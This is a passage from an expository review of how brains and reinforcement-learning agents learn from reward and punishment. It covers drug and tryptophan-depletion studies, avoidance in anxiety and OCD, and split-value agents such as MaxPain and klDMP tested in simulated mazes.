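Here $Q$ is what the person has learned about each response and $V$ is the value of the picture, which is positive if it offers wins and negative if it threatens losses. The number $b$ measures the person's general tendency to press, and $\pi$ sets how strongly the picture's value encourages or discourages pressing. The typical volunteer had a $b$ of 1.14 and a $\pi$ of 0.27.

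When a volunteer has not yet learned which response is right, the two $Q$ values are equal. Without random lapses, the model then predicts a press 90% of the time for a picture worth 4 and 51% of the time for one worth −4. Levodopa lowered $\pi$, and halving $\pi$ in the model brings these rates closer together, to 84% and 65%. Citalopram raised $b$, and adding 1 to $b$ in the model increases both rates, to 96% and 74%.

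Neither result fits the opponent theories well. If dopamine ties reward to action, levodopa should have strengthened the bias. Guitart-Masip and colleagues suggest that it may instead have helped the prefrontal cortex to override automatic responses. If serotonin restrains action, citalopram should have reduced pressing. But a single dose can lower serotonin in the cortex, because serotonin neurons respond to the initial rise by releasing less, so the increase in pressing could still fit the theory. The evidence is also modest, since the two drug groups differed significantly in only one of the four conditions, the one in which people had to hold back to win.

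### Lowering serotonin through diet

The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. Researchers can lower serotonin for a few hours by giving volunteers a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan, a method called tryptophan depletion. In *Reconciling the role of serotonin in behavioral inhibition and aversion*, Crockett and colleagues (2009) used this method to test whether serotonin matters for punishment, for inhibition or for the link between them. Their volunteers normally responded more slowly when responses could bring punishment. Depletion abolished this slowing but did not affect their general ability to withhold a response or to report which outcomes were bad. Serotonin therefore seemed to matter for the link between punishment and inhibition, where Boureau and Dayan's two axes meet. A follow-up by the same group, which Guitart-Masip and colleagues cite, attributed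 the slowing to a Pavlovian response.

*Studying the effects of dietary body weight-adjusted acute tryptophan depletion on punishment-related behavioral inhibition* (Gaber et al., 2015) tested 24 healthy adults with and without tryptophan depletion and did not find the effect. The volunteers were faster and more accurate overall after depletion. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but the result is evidence against a large one.

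Experiments on fear learning also disagree. In *The Influence of Serotonin on Fear Learning* (2012), serotonin depletion weakened both the brain's prediction errors and the body's reaction to a cue for an unpleasant event. In *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans* (2021), Kanen, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues found that depletion strengthened the first stage of fear learning. Depleted volunteers then adjusted poorly when the shocks moved from one cue to another and, in a separate experiment, when different actions began to work. Similarly, mice kept licking for water after Matias and colleagues silenced their serotonin neurons. In both species, low serotonin made it harder to drop a prediction or habit that no longer worked.

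### Three explanations for excessive avoidance

Anxious people may avoid too much because they learn too fast from punishment, give it too much weight or learn too slowly that a danger has gone. A small change to the learning rule separates the first two explanations:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(\rho\, r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the same as before, and the new term, the sensitivity $\rho$, controls how much each outcome matters. Suppose a place gives a shock worth −20 on every visit until the shocks stop. The typical learner has an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a $\rho$ of 1. The fast learner has twice that $\alpha$, the sensitive learner has twice that $\rho$, and the learner that is slow to learn safety uses an $\alpha$ of 0.05 on visits without a shock.

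| Learner | Estimate after one shock | After many shocks | After 10 more visits without a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | −2 | −20 | −7.0 |
| Fast | −4 | −20 | −2.1 |
| Sensitive | −4 | −40 | −13.9 |
| Slow to learn safety | −2 | −20 | −12.0 |

The fast learner and the sensitive learner look the same after one shock. Only a longer experiment can tell them apart, because the sensitive learner settles on a worse estimate. The fast learner also recovers soonest if it keeps visiting, so fast learning alone is a poor explanation for fear that lasts. Fast learning could still cause lasting avoidance through the hot stove effect, if one early shock made the learner stop visiting for good.

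### Faster learning from punishment

Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, combined 27 articles covering 3,085 people, of whom 1,242 had a mood or anxiety disorder. A conventional meta-analysis showed no clear difference between patients and controls in how fast they learned from punishment (SMD −0.04, interval −0.31 to 0.23). Only 14 of the articles reported that learning rate, so Pike and Robinson also tried a new method, in which they used each person's fitted model to simulate choices on five standard tasks and then fitted a common set of models to those choices. With this method, patients learned slightly faster than controls from punishment (SMD 0.107) and very slightly more slowly from reward (SMD −0.021).

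An SMD of 0.107 means that a random patient would have a higher punishment learning rate than a random healthy person about 53% of the time. The published interval, 0.107 to 0.108, is far too narrow to describe uncertainty about patients in general, because researchers can simulate as much data as they like without adding any people. With 1,242 patients and 1,843 others, sampling error would give an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.18, before allowing for differences between studies.

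The analysis also pooled anxiety with depression, as *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (2023) notes. *Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety* (Haynes, Sullivan‑Toole and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in a study of 293 parents. Participants saw one of four card decks at a time and chose whether to play it, without knowing that two decks lost money in the long run. Those who had ever had an anxiety disorder learned faster from losses, while those with a history of depression or substance use disorder did not. The effect was small, with a regression coefficient of 0.15 (interval 0.01 to 0.28).

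*Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies in an uncertain world* (2024) argues that some differences in people's fitted learning rates come from their choice of strategy rather than from how fast they learn. For instance, someone who repeats a familiar choice can look like a slow learner.

### Heavier weighting of punishment

*Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023) adapted an animal test in which pressing a lever brings both food and shocks. People taking part online chose between two options on each of 200 trials. One option gave rewards more often than the other, but it was also the only one that sometimes played a scream mixed with a high-pitched sound. The chances of reward and of the sound drifted during the task, so people had to keep learning.

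In samples of 369 and 629 people, those who felt more anxious during the task chose the noisy option less often and so missed out on rewards. The model that best explained their choices kept separate estimates of reward and punishment. More anxious people gave punishment more weight relative to reward, and this explained their avoidance better than their learning rate did. The correlations were small, equivalent to about 0.13 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. When Yamamori and colleagues allowed for how unpleasant each person found the sound, anxiety still predicted avoidance, but the weighting no longer explained the link.

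The best model was a split learner, but a single-signal learner could also give rewards and punishments different weights. Separate learning rates are harder to reproduce with a single signal, but the punishment learning rate was the least reliable measure in the study. Among 57 people who repeated the task, the correlation between their first and second rates was −0.45, so those with a high rate the first time tended to have a low rate the second time.

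Symptoms of clinical anxiety predicted how anxious people felt during the task, but not how much they avoided. Few participants had severe symptoms, so the study may have missed a link that exists in patients. The task may also have missed a tendency to freeze or hold back, because both options required a response. In *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017) tested 101 people for that tendency with a go/no-go task under threat of shock. Those with mood and anxiety disorders relied more on Pavlovian avoidance, which is consistent with stronger behavioural inhibition.

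A person can also avoid a risky option because its rewards matter less to them. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which depression was associated with a weaker bias towards rewarded options (SMD 0.64). That difference is much larger than the one Pike and Robinson found for punishment learning. The 2026 study itself found normal learning in people who take little pleasure in things. An experiment can distinguish weak sensitivity to reward from strong sensitivity to punishment only if it varies reward and punishment independently, as Yamamori and colleagues did. They measured avoidance with a ratio that combines the two sensitivities, but in their second sample anxiety was also associated with greater sensitivity to punishment on its own.

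### Slower learning about safety

Avoidance can prevent the extinction of fear, so in *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction*, Kerr, Purves and colleagues (2026) showed participants the warning signal regardless of what the participants did. Through a smartphone app, 145 young adults saw two circles, one of which usually came before an unpleasantly loud noise. Each time, they rated how strongly they expected the noise. After a break, they saw both circles again for 36 trials with no noise.

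People with more anxiety symptoms learned more slowly that the harmless circle was safe (correlation −0.21) and that the other circle had become safe (−0.22). They were no faster to learn that a circle was dangerous, although Kerr and colleagues had predicted they would be. These effects are also small, and most participants had mild symptoms or none. The study measured what people expected but not what they would give up to avoid the noise.

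This result may help to reconcile the conflicting findings on punishment learning rates, which come from models that define the rate differently. In Yamamori and colleagues' model, one rate covers both hearing the sound and not hearing it, and anxious people had a lower rate. Slow learning about safety could produce this lower rate even if they learned about danger at a normal speed. In Haynes and colleagues' model, the rate applies only to losses, and people with a history of anxiety had a higher rate.

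Evidence from patients is weaker. In *Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder* (2022), Roberts, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues compared 27 healthy people with 28 people who had this disorder, which involves persistent and uncontrollable worry. One of two angry faces sometimes came with a shock, and partway through, the shocks switched to the other face. The patients sweated more than the healthy people in response to both faces. Just after the switch, their sweating did not clearly differ between the dangerous face and the safe one, but later it did. Averaged over the whole experiment, the difference between their responses to the two faces was not significantly smaller than in healthy people.

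### Avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) feel driven to repeat actions such as washing or checking, often to prevent some harm. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), Gillan and colleagues trained 25 patients and 25 other people to prevent shocks by responding to warning signals. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes, so one signal no longer warned of a shock. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), the two groups behaved alike after brief training with three trials per signal. After another 30 trials per signal, the patients responded more than the others to the signal that no longer mattered. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a follow-up with 37 patients and 33 others, also found that the patients kept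 responding more.

Roberts and colleagues gave their patients with generalised anxiety a similar test, using foot pedals, and told everyone when one shock was no longer possible. Nine patients and five healthy people kept pressing the pedal to avoid that shock, but the difference was not significant, and the two groups averaged about the same number of unnecessary presses (1.50 and 1.64). The anxious patients had reacted strongly to threats in the experiment with faces, but they did not form unusually persistent avoidance habits. Strong fear and persistent avoidance can therefore occur separately, as they did in the dogs that kept jumping after their fear had faded.

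Slow learning about safety probably doesn't explain responses that continue after the experimenter has visibly removed the threat. The actor–critic model explains them more easily, because the actor's habit can survive a change in what the person expects. But long training does not reliably create such habits in healthy people, as the failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* show. Brain scans in the follow-up study also suggested that the patients had a problem with the goal-directed control that normally overrides habits, rather than unusually strong habits.

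The cause may not be specific to punishment either. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual behaviours in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2015) tested people with OCD on a different task, in which they could win or lose money. They relied on habit more than people without OCD when working for rewards, but not when trying to avoid losses. Losing money may be too mild to produce the effect that shocks did, and the task measured early learning, not behaviour after long training. If the result holds for stronger punishments, persistent avoidance in OCD would come from a general problem with controlling habits, which a learner could have whether or not it processed reward and punishment separately.

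## Artificial agents that learn reward and punishment separately

Researchers have to infer from choices or recordings whether a brain keeps separate estimates of reward and punishment. They can instead build one artificial agent that keeps separate estimates and another that learns from a single signal, and compare the two. Some comparisons need no experiment, because under certain conditions the two agents always behave identically.

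### When the split makes no difference

Let $r^+$ be the reward at each step and $r^-$ the punishment, which is zero or negative. A single-signal learner receives their sum, $r = r^+ + r^-$. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to the policy $\pi$. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r^+_{t+k+1}\right] + E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r^-_{t+k+1}\right] = Q^\pi_+(s,a) + Q^\pi_-(s,a)$$

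van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same reasoning for a reward split into any number of parts.

The two learners also match while they are still learning. Each half of the split learner has its own prediction error:

$$\delta^+ = r^+ + \gamma V^+(s') - V^+(s) \qquad \delta^- = r^- + \gamma V^-(s') - V^-(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Adding the two errors gives the single-signal learner's error, with $V = V^+ + V^-$. If both halves use the single-signal learner's learning rate, discount factor and policy, and their starting values sum to its starting values, the sums stay equal to its values after every step. A split learner that chooses by the sum then makes the same choices as the single-signal learner, including its mistakes.

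Weighting the two halves differently has less effect than it seems to. Let $w$ now be the weight on reward and $1-w$ the weight on punishment. The risky path has an average reward of 10 and an average punishment of −4, so its score is $10w - 4(1-w) = 14w - 4$. The safe path scores $4w$. The risky path scores higher only when $14w - 4 > 4w$, that is, when $w > 0.4$.

| Weight on reward | Risky path | Safe path | Same choice in a single-signal learner |
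|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Punishments unchanged |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Punishments multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Punishments multiplied by 2.33 |

The multiplier is $(1-w)/w$, so a single-signal learner that counts each shock as −30 instead of −20 is exactly as cautious as a split learner with $w = 0.4$.

The split does have practical uses even here. A split learner has stored 10 and −4 separately, so an engineer can change $w$ and see a different choice on the next trip. A single-signal learner has stored only the total, 6, and has to learn again. (In a longer task, the new weight would also change the agent's later actions, and both stored values would be out of date.)

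Separate values also show why an agent prefers one action to another, which a single total cannot do. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of a car in a racing game that may swerve either to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

### Different speeds and time horizons

The equivalence no longer holds when the halves learn at different speeds. Suppose an agent has a learning rate of 0.1 for rewards and 0.3 for punishments, and gets a shock on its first trip along the risky path. Its reward estimate rises to 1 and its punishment estimate falls to −6, for a total of −5. After the same trip, a single-signal learner with a rate of 0.1 would have an estimate of −1. If both keep taking the path, their estimates average 6 in the long run, so the faster punishment learning makes the split learner more cautious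 only at first.

A single-signal learner can't get the same effect by learning faster from bad surprises. With a rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones, its estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

$$0.8 \times 0.1 \times (10 - V) = 0.2 \times 0.3 \times (V + 10)$$

This gives a $V$ of about 1.4, below both the true average of 6 and the safe path's 4. This learner will tend to underrate the risky path however much experience it has. The split has an advantage here because it allows early caution without a permanent bias, provided the agent keeps visiting the path.

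The reward and punishment halves can also use different discount factors, which set how much future outcomes count. An outcome 20 steps away keeps 12% of its weight with a factor of 0.9 and 82% with a factor of 0.99. An agent that used 0.9 for rewards and 0.99 for punishments would give distant punishments substantial weight while mostly ignoring distant rewards.

*A Story of Two Streams* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent of this general kind, called Split Q-learning. Its reward and punishment halves each have their own weight for new outcomes and their own rate of forgetting old ones. Different settings of these weights and rates imitate features of psychiatric and neurological disorders.

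### Different assumptions about later actions

So far, both halves have evaluated the same policy. Most agents improve their policy as they learn, and a common method, Q-learning, does this by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. Its target for $Q(s,a)$ is:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In a split learner, the next action that is best for gaining reward may not be best for avoiding punishment, so the designer has to choose which next action to use when updating each half.

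Suppose two rooms each have two exits. In the guarded room, food worth 10 and a predator worth −20 are behind the same exit, and nothing is behind the other. In the divided room, the food is behind one exit and the predator is behind the other. An agent that chooses well would get 0 in the guarded room and 10 in the divided room. The table shows the value of each room under different assumptions, without discounting.

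| Next action that the halves assume | Guarded room | Divided room |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the best total | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Each half's own best | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| A random one | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Best for reward, worst for punishment | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

Only the first assumption distinguishes the rooms. The others lose track of whether the same action leads to both the food and the predator.

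Russell and Zimdars had already found, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), that an agent performs worse than it could if each part assumes its own best action. If all the parts instead learn from the action the agent actually takes, the agent can reach the best overall policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues later proved similarly that a Q-learning agent converges to the same policy as an ideal single-signal learner if every part assumes the action with the best total, and that each part's value is then correct for that policy.

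They also showed that the alternative can fail badly. In a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, each part of an agent estimated value as if the agent would always take the action best for that part. The agent reached the cell below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the task. Walking into the wall seemed better because the estimate for gold was calculated as if the agent would go back for the gold, and the estimate for treasure as if it would take the treasure.

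In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call such a trap an attractor. Suppose an agent can reach either of two goals, each worth 10, and reaching one ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to a goal is worth 10. Waiting one step appears to be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, because each half's estimate assumes that the agent will go to that half's goal next. The agent waits, makes the same calculation and waits again. Breaking ties at random does not help, because waiting scores higher than going to either goal.

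The trap also appeared in Laroche and colleagues' Pac-Boy, a maze game with 1 point for each fruit and a penalty of 10 for touching a ghost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. This behavior came from a conflict between estimates for different fruits, though it might look like fear to an observer.

### The Hybrid Reward Architecture and the ghosts

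Separate values can cause such errors, but one reason to use them is that several simple quantities may be easier for a neural network to learn than one complicated quantity. van Seijen and colleagues tested this idea with their Hybrid Reward Architecture, which gives each part of the reward its own output, or head, and adds the outputs to choose an action.

Their main test was the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. They added a 1,000-point penalty for touching a ghost and gave each object in the game its own head. The table compares the agent's scores with those of people, the best earlier agents and a standard actor–critic agent that received similarly processed images.

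| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| People | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agents | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Standard agent with processed images | 2,423 | 589 |

Van Seijen and colleagues also gave the split agent information that the standard agent lacked, including which objects mattered and how their values depended on location. In a simpler test, where an agent collected fruit in a grid, both designs used the same network, and the split design again learned better. Because that grid contained no punishments, the benefit came from simpler learning rather than from separating good outcomes from bad.

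An early version of the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent developed something close to excessive avoidance. Its score rose to about 10,000 and then fell as training continued. Van Seijen and colleagues wrote that the agent became more easily "scared by the ghosts" as it learned. When only a few pellets remained, their combined value was too small to outweigh the negative value of the ghosts, and the agent had trouble finishing levels.

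The likely cause was that each head estimated what would happen if Ms. Pac-Man moved at random, and random moves near a ghost are dangerous even when a skilled player could escape. Because the heads' values add up to the total value for any fixed policy, a single-signal learner that evaluated random moves would have overestimated the danger in the same way. The split did make the problem easier to fix, since a single-signal learner has no separate prize value to rescale. Van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the combined value of the pellets and other prizes to lie between 0 and 1, so that the last pellet still mattered, and reduced the ghost penalty to 10 to match.

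### MaxPain

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, argued that best-case predictions do not always produce the safest behaviour. Their algorithm, MaxPain, therefore uses the best case for reward and the worst case for punishment. After each action it makes two updates:

$$Q^+(s,a) \leftarrow Q^+(s,a) + \alpha\left[r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a') - Q^+(s,a)\right]$$

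$$Q^-(s,a) \leftarrow Q^-(s,a) + \alpha\left[r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a') - Q^-(s,a)\right]$$

Punishments are negative, so the action with the minimum value is the most painful one available. Over many updates, $Q^-$ comes to estimate the punishment an agent would receive if it sought as much pain as possible. MaxPain scales and combines the two values so that the agent favours actions with a high $Q^+$ and avoids those with a very negative $Q^-$.

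The minimum matters because the usual best-case update does not pass back any danger that the agent could avoid. In both rooms above, the best case for punishment is 0, so the agent gets no warning before it enters. With the minimum, the −20 spreads back to the door and to the places that lead there. Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, confirmed this in two small simulated environments with penalties but no rewards, where penalties spread effectively to earlier states only when the update was weighted towards the worst action.

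An early warning is most useful while an agent is still unskilled and might take the wrong exit by accident. Elfwing and Seymour reported much safer early exploration and better learning in a grid world and in a version of mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

With equal weights on reward and punishment, MaxPain avoids the divided room even after it has learned to choose the correct exit there. It values the room at −10 before halving, so it prefers a safe path worth 4. Raising the weight on reward above 0.77 makes it enter the divided room, but also the guarded one. The agent in Zorowitz and colleagues' model of anxiety is similarly pessimistic and expects to choose badly later, but MaxPain applies this pessimism only to punishment.

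Independent evidence for MaxPain is limited. Lin and colleagues tested it and found that it performed poorly at Pac-Man. However, they describe its updates as picking the best and worst actions from a shared value, whereas Wang and Uchibe describe two separate values. The two groups may therefore have tested different algorithms.

### Deep MaxPain and the mixing of policies

Deep MaxPain, which Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe developed from 2018, replaces the tables of values with neural networks. It also combines the halves differently. Each half first turns its values into probabilities for the available actions, and the agent then mixes the two sets of probabilities. With a weight $w$ on the reward-seeking policy, the mixture is:

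$$\pi(a \mid s) = w\,\pi_{\text{goal}}(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)$$

Each policy gives an action a probability proportional to $e^{\eta Q}$, where a larger $\eta$ makes the action with the higher $Q$ more likely. With $\eta$ at 0.5, the reward-seeking policy chooses the risky path 95% of the time and the pain-avoiding policy 12% of the time.

| Size of the shock | Equal mixture of the two policies | One policy based on the sum of the two values |
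|---|---|---|
| −20 | 54% | 73% |
| −200 | 48% | Almost 0% |

The percentages show how often the agent takes the risky path. Mixing policies makes it more cautious about the ordinary shock, but making the shock ten times worse then barely changes its behavior, because the pain-avoiding policy was already close to its limit and controls only half of the mixture. A fixed weight therefore discards information about how bad a danger is. Deep MaxPain can adjust the weight during learning according to the strength of each half, which should reduce the problem.

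Wang and Uchibe's 2024 version, softDMP, also softens the choice between the best and worst cases. It replaces the maximum and minimum with an average that can lean either way:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} e^{\eta\, Q(s,a)}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions, and $\eta$ may be negative. Suppose one action has a punishment value of −20 and the other 0. A very large positive $\eta$ gives the best case, 0, and a very large negative one gives the worst case, −20. The result is −5.7 when $\eta$ is 0.1, the plain average of −10 when $\eta$ is near zero, and −14.3 when $\eta$ is −0.1. Designers can choose how pessimistic the punishment half should be by setting $\eta$.

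### How avoidance starves the punishment learner

Because the punishment half is pessimistic, it has to learn how bad the worst action is, which requires examples of bad actions. But the pain-avoiding policy helps decide what the agent does, and the better it works, the fewer such examples the agent produces. Avoidance can therefore stop the agent from learning how far a danger extends, as well as from learning that a danger has gone (the hot stove effect).

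Deep-learning agents usually store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. If most of the buffer contains uneventful trips, the punishment half rarely sees a collision. Wang and Uchibe's solution is to use two buffers. For each experience they calculate:

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{pain}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{pain}}(a \mid s) + \pi_{\text{goal}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{pain}}$ is the policy that would seek out punishment. If this policy would take an action with probability 0.8 and the reward-seeking policy would take the same action with probability 0.2, then $D$ is 0.8. Experiences with a high $D$ go into the buffer for punishment learning, and the rest into the buffer for reward learning.

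In 2026, Wang and Uchibe compared this arrangement with a single buffer and with no buffer in a simulated three-room maze. Separate buffers sped up learning and reduced collisions. They also gave the agent a much clearer map of where punishment lay, while its map of reward hardly changed. However, a second buffer only makes better use of collisions that have already happened, so it can't inform the agent about hazards it has never encountered.

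### Coupling the two policies

In the earlier designs, the two halves learn separately and meet only when the agent acts. Wang and Uchibe's 2026 system, klDMP, makes each policy influence the other's learning. Each half tries to achieve its own aim but pays a price for moving too far from the other half's policy. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The resulting policies satisfy:

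$$\pi_{\text{goal}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^+(s,a)}$$

$$\pi_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{goal}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^-(s,a)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". A smaller $\eta$ gives more weight to the other half's policy and less to the agent's own values. When Wang and Uchibe reduced $\eta$ in a simple maze, the reward-seeking routes became steadily more cautious.

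In the two-path example with $\eta$ at 0.5, the uncoupled reward-seeking policy chooses the risky path 95% of the time. Coupling it to the pain-avoiding policy, which chooses that path 12% of the time, lowers the figure to 73%. An agent that added the two values would choose the risky path exactly as often, so a single round of coupling gives the same policy as a single signal.

In repeated rounds, the pain-avoiding policy starts from the 73%, the reward-seeking policy builds on the result, and so on. If the values stay the same, the probability of the risky path rises to 88% after two rounds and 99% after five, even though the agent has learned nothing new. This happens because each policy uses the other's output as if it were independent evidence, when that output is partly based on the policy's own earlier output.

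Wang and Uchibe found that such overconfidence can suppress punishment learning. In klDMP, the reward-seeking policy also sets how much each possible next action counts when the punishment half looks ahead:

$$y^- = r^- - \frac{\gamma}{\eta}\log\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{goal}}(a' \mid s')\, e^{-\eta Q^-(s',a')}$$

The punishment half moves its estimate towards the target $y^-$. Suppose the next state offers a dangerous action worth −20 and a harmless one worth 0, with $\eta$ at 0.1 and no discounting.

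| Probability of the dangerous action in the reward-seeking policy | Warning passed back |
|---|---|
| 50% | −14.3 |
| 1% | −0.6 |
| 1%, after mixing with 30% of a uniform policy | −6.9 |

If the reward-seeking policy becomes nearly deterministic too early, the punishment half of the agent gives almost no warning of danger. In a maze, that policy seldom heads straight for a wall, so the punishment half may never learn that the space beside the wall is dangerous. The agent then cuts corners and risks a collision whenever its movement is imprecise or exploratory.

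Wang and Uchibe saw this kind of behaviour in a grid maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each collision. Without a safeguard, warnings failed to spread and the agent took risky shortcuts. Mixing 30% of a uniform policy into each half's policy before passing it to the other half, as in the last row of the table, restored the warnings and led to safer routes. Over five runs, mixing in 30% to 60% gave the best balance of short routes and few collisions, and it helped most when the coupling was strong.

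The safeguard therefore works by weakening the coupling between the reward and punishment learners. This complicates the suggestion that the two should interact closely because the brain's reward and punishment pathways do. In the tail of the mouse striatum, the danger signal worked largely independently of the signals for water, and mice without it took more risks. Coupling an artificial punishment learner too tightly to the pursuit of reward can also make an agent take more risks.

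### The robot simulations

Wang and Uchibe then tested klDMP on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range finder. The robot had to reach a cylinder in each of three mazes: one U-shaped, one T-shaped and one with three rooms. Reaching the cylinder earned a reward of 5, and each collision brought a penalty of 0.5. They compared two single-signal learners with two split learners, running each five times in each maze.

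| Method | Signals | How it looks ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | One | Best next action | Longest routes and most collisions, especially in the three-room maze |
| Soft Q-learning | One | Average over next actions | Far fewer collisions than DQN, but cautious and fairly long routes |
| softDMP | Two | Softened best case for reward and worst case for punishment | Fast early fall in collisions and short routes, but variable safety in the three-room maze |
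| klDMP | Two | The same, with coupled policies | Slower start, competitive routes and more stable safety than softDMP |

DQN is a standard form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The results favour the split learners overall, and klDMP's main advantage over softDMP was steadier behaviour rather than faster learning. But five runs per maze are few for judging stability, and all the mazes were simulated.

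DQN and soft Q-learning, the two single-signal learners, received the same rewards and penalties, but soft Q-learning collided much less because it averaged over its possible next actions instead of counting only the best one. A large part of the improvement over DQN therefore did not require learning reward and punishment separately.

The tuning also favoured klDMP, because Wang and Uchibe searched for its best settings in these experiments but took the settings for soft Q-learning and softDMP from their earlier work. The split learners also differed from the single-signal learners in having separate replay buffers and pessimistic updates, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

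### The missing comparison

All the single-signal learners in the robot experiments had a collision penalty of 0.5, which may be too small. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a shortcut reduces a trip from 100 steps to 80 but causes a collision at step 40. Reaching the goal sooner raises its discounted value from 1.83 to 2.24, a gain of 0.41. The discounted penalty for the collision is only 0.33, so even a perfect single-signal learner would take the shortcut. If the penalty were 1, its discounted value would be 0.67 and the same learner would take the longer route.

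A fair test would train single-signal learners with a range of collision penalties and plot each one's route length against its collision rate. Separating reward from punishment would have shown an advantage if klDMP had fewer collisions than any single-signal learner with equally short routes. Without this comparison, klDMP's advantage could come simply from weighting collisions more heavily.

Methods for choosing the penalty already exist. *ROSARL* (2023) describes a single-signal learner that estimates the penalty during training. The agent tracks the highest and lowest rewards and values it has encountered, and replaces the reward in an unsafe state with a penalty at least as large as the gap between those extremes. With the robot's rewards, this rule would set the penalty at 5.5 or more, at least 11 times the penalty Wang and Uchibe used.

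*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a penalty that guarantees safety under certain conditions. An unsafe state traps the agent for good and costs it $C$ at every later step. If every unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps, the best policy takes only safe actions when:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

$r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 5, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $H$ is 10, $C$ has to exceed about 0.53 per step. The guarantee applies to the best policy, and an agent may still cause harm while learning it.

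The formula works only if rewards have a known upper limit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that if rewards can grow without limit, no fixed penalty for violating a norm is enough, because some reward will always outweigh it. Its agent therefore keeps separate values for expected reward and the expected number of violations.

Two values solve this problem only if the agent does more than add them. If the reward on the risky path rose from 10 to 1,000, a weighted sum with $w$ at 0.3 would favour that path, just as a single signal would. A rule that rejected any path with an average punishment worse than −3 would still exclude it, since its average punishment remains −4. Such a rule, like the constraints in safe reinforcement learning, needs a separate estimate of punishment. In the robot mazes, where no reward exceeded 5, a larger penalty might have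 been enough.

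## Simulated agents that avoid too much

The early *Ms. Pac-Man* agent became too cautious by accident. Other researchers have made agents avoid too much on purpose, to model anxiety and chronic pain or to study how caution interferes with learning. Such agents are evidence of a link between excessive avoidance and separate punishment learning only if the avoidance develops as the agent learns. If it follows directly from a setting the researchers chose, the simulation provides little evidence about its cause. An agent with a single signal should also not avoid too much.

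### A fear value beside an ordinary learner

The most detailed of these models comes from Mahajan and colleagues. Its instrumental system is ordinary Q-learning from the net outcome $R$, while its Pavlovian fear system uses only the punishment, $p = -\min(R, 0)$. A painful outcome of −0.1 gives a $p$ of 0.1, and any reward gives a $p$ of 0. The agent then learns a fear value for each state:

$$V_p(s) \leftarrow V_p(s) + \alpha\left[p + \gamma V_p(s') - V_p(s)\right]$$

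This value belongs to a place, not to an action. It influences behaviour by making a fixed set of withdrawal actions more attractive:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega\,V_p(s) \quad \text{if } a \text{ is a withdrawal action}$$

$$\text{score}(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) \quad \text{for any other action}$$

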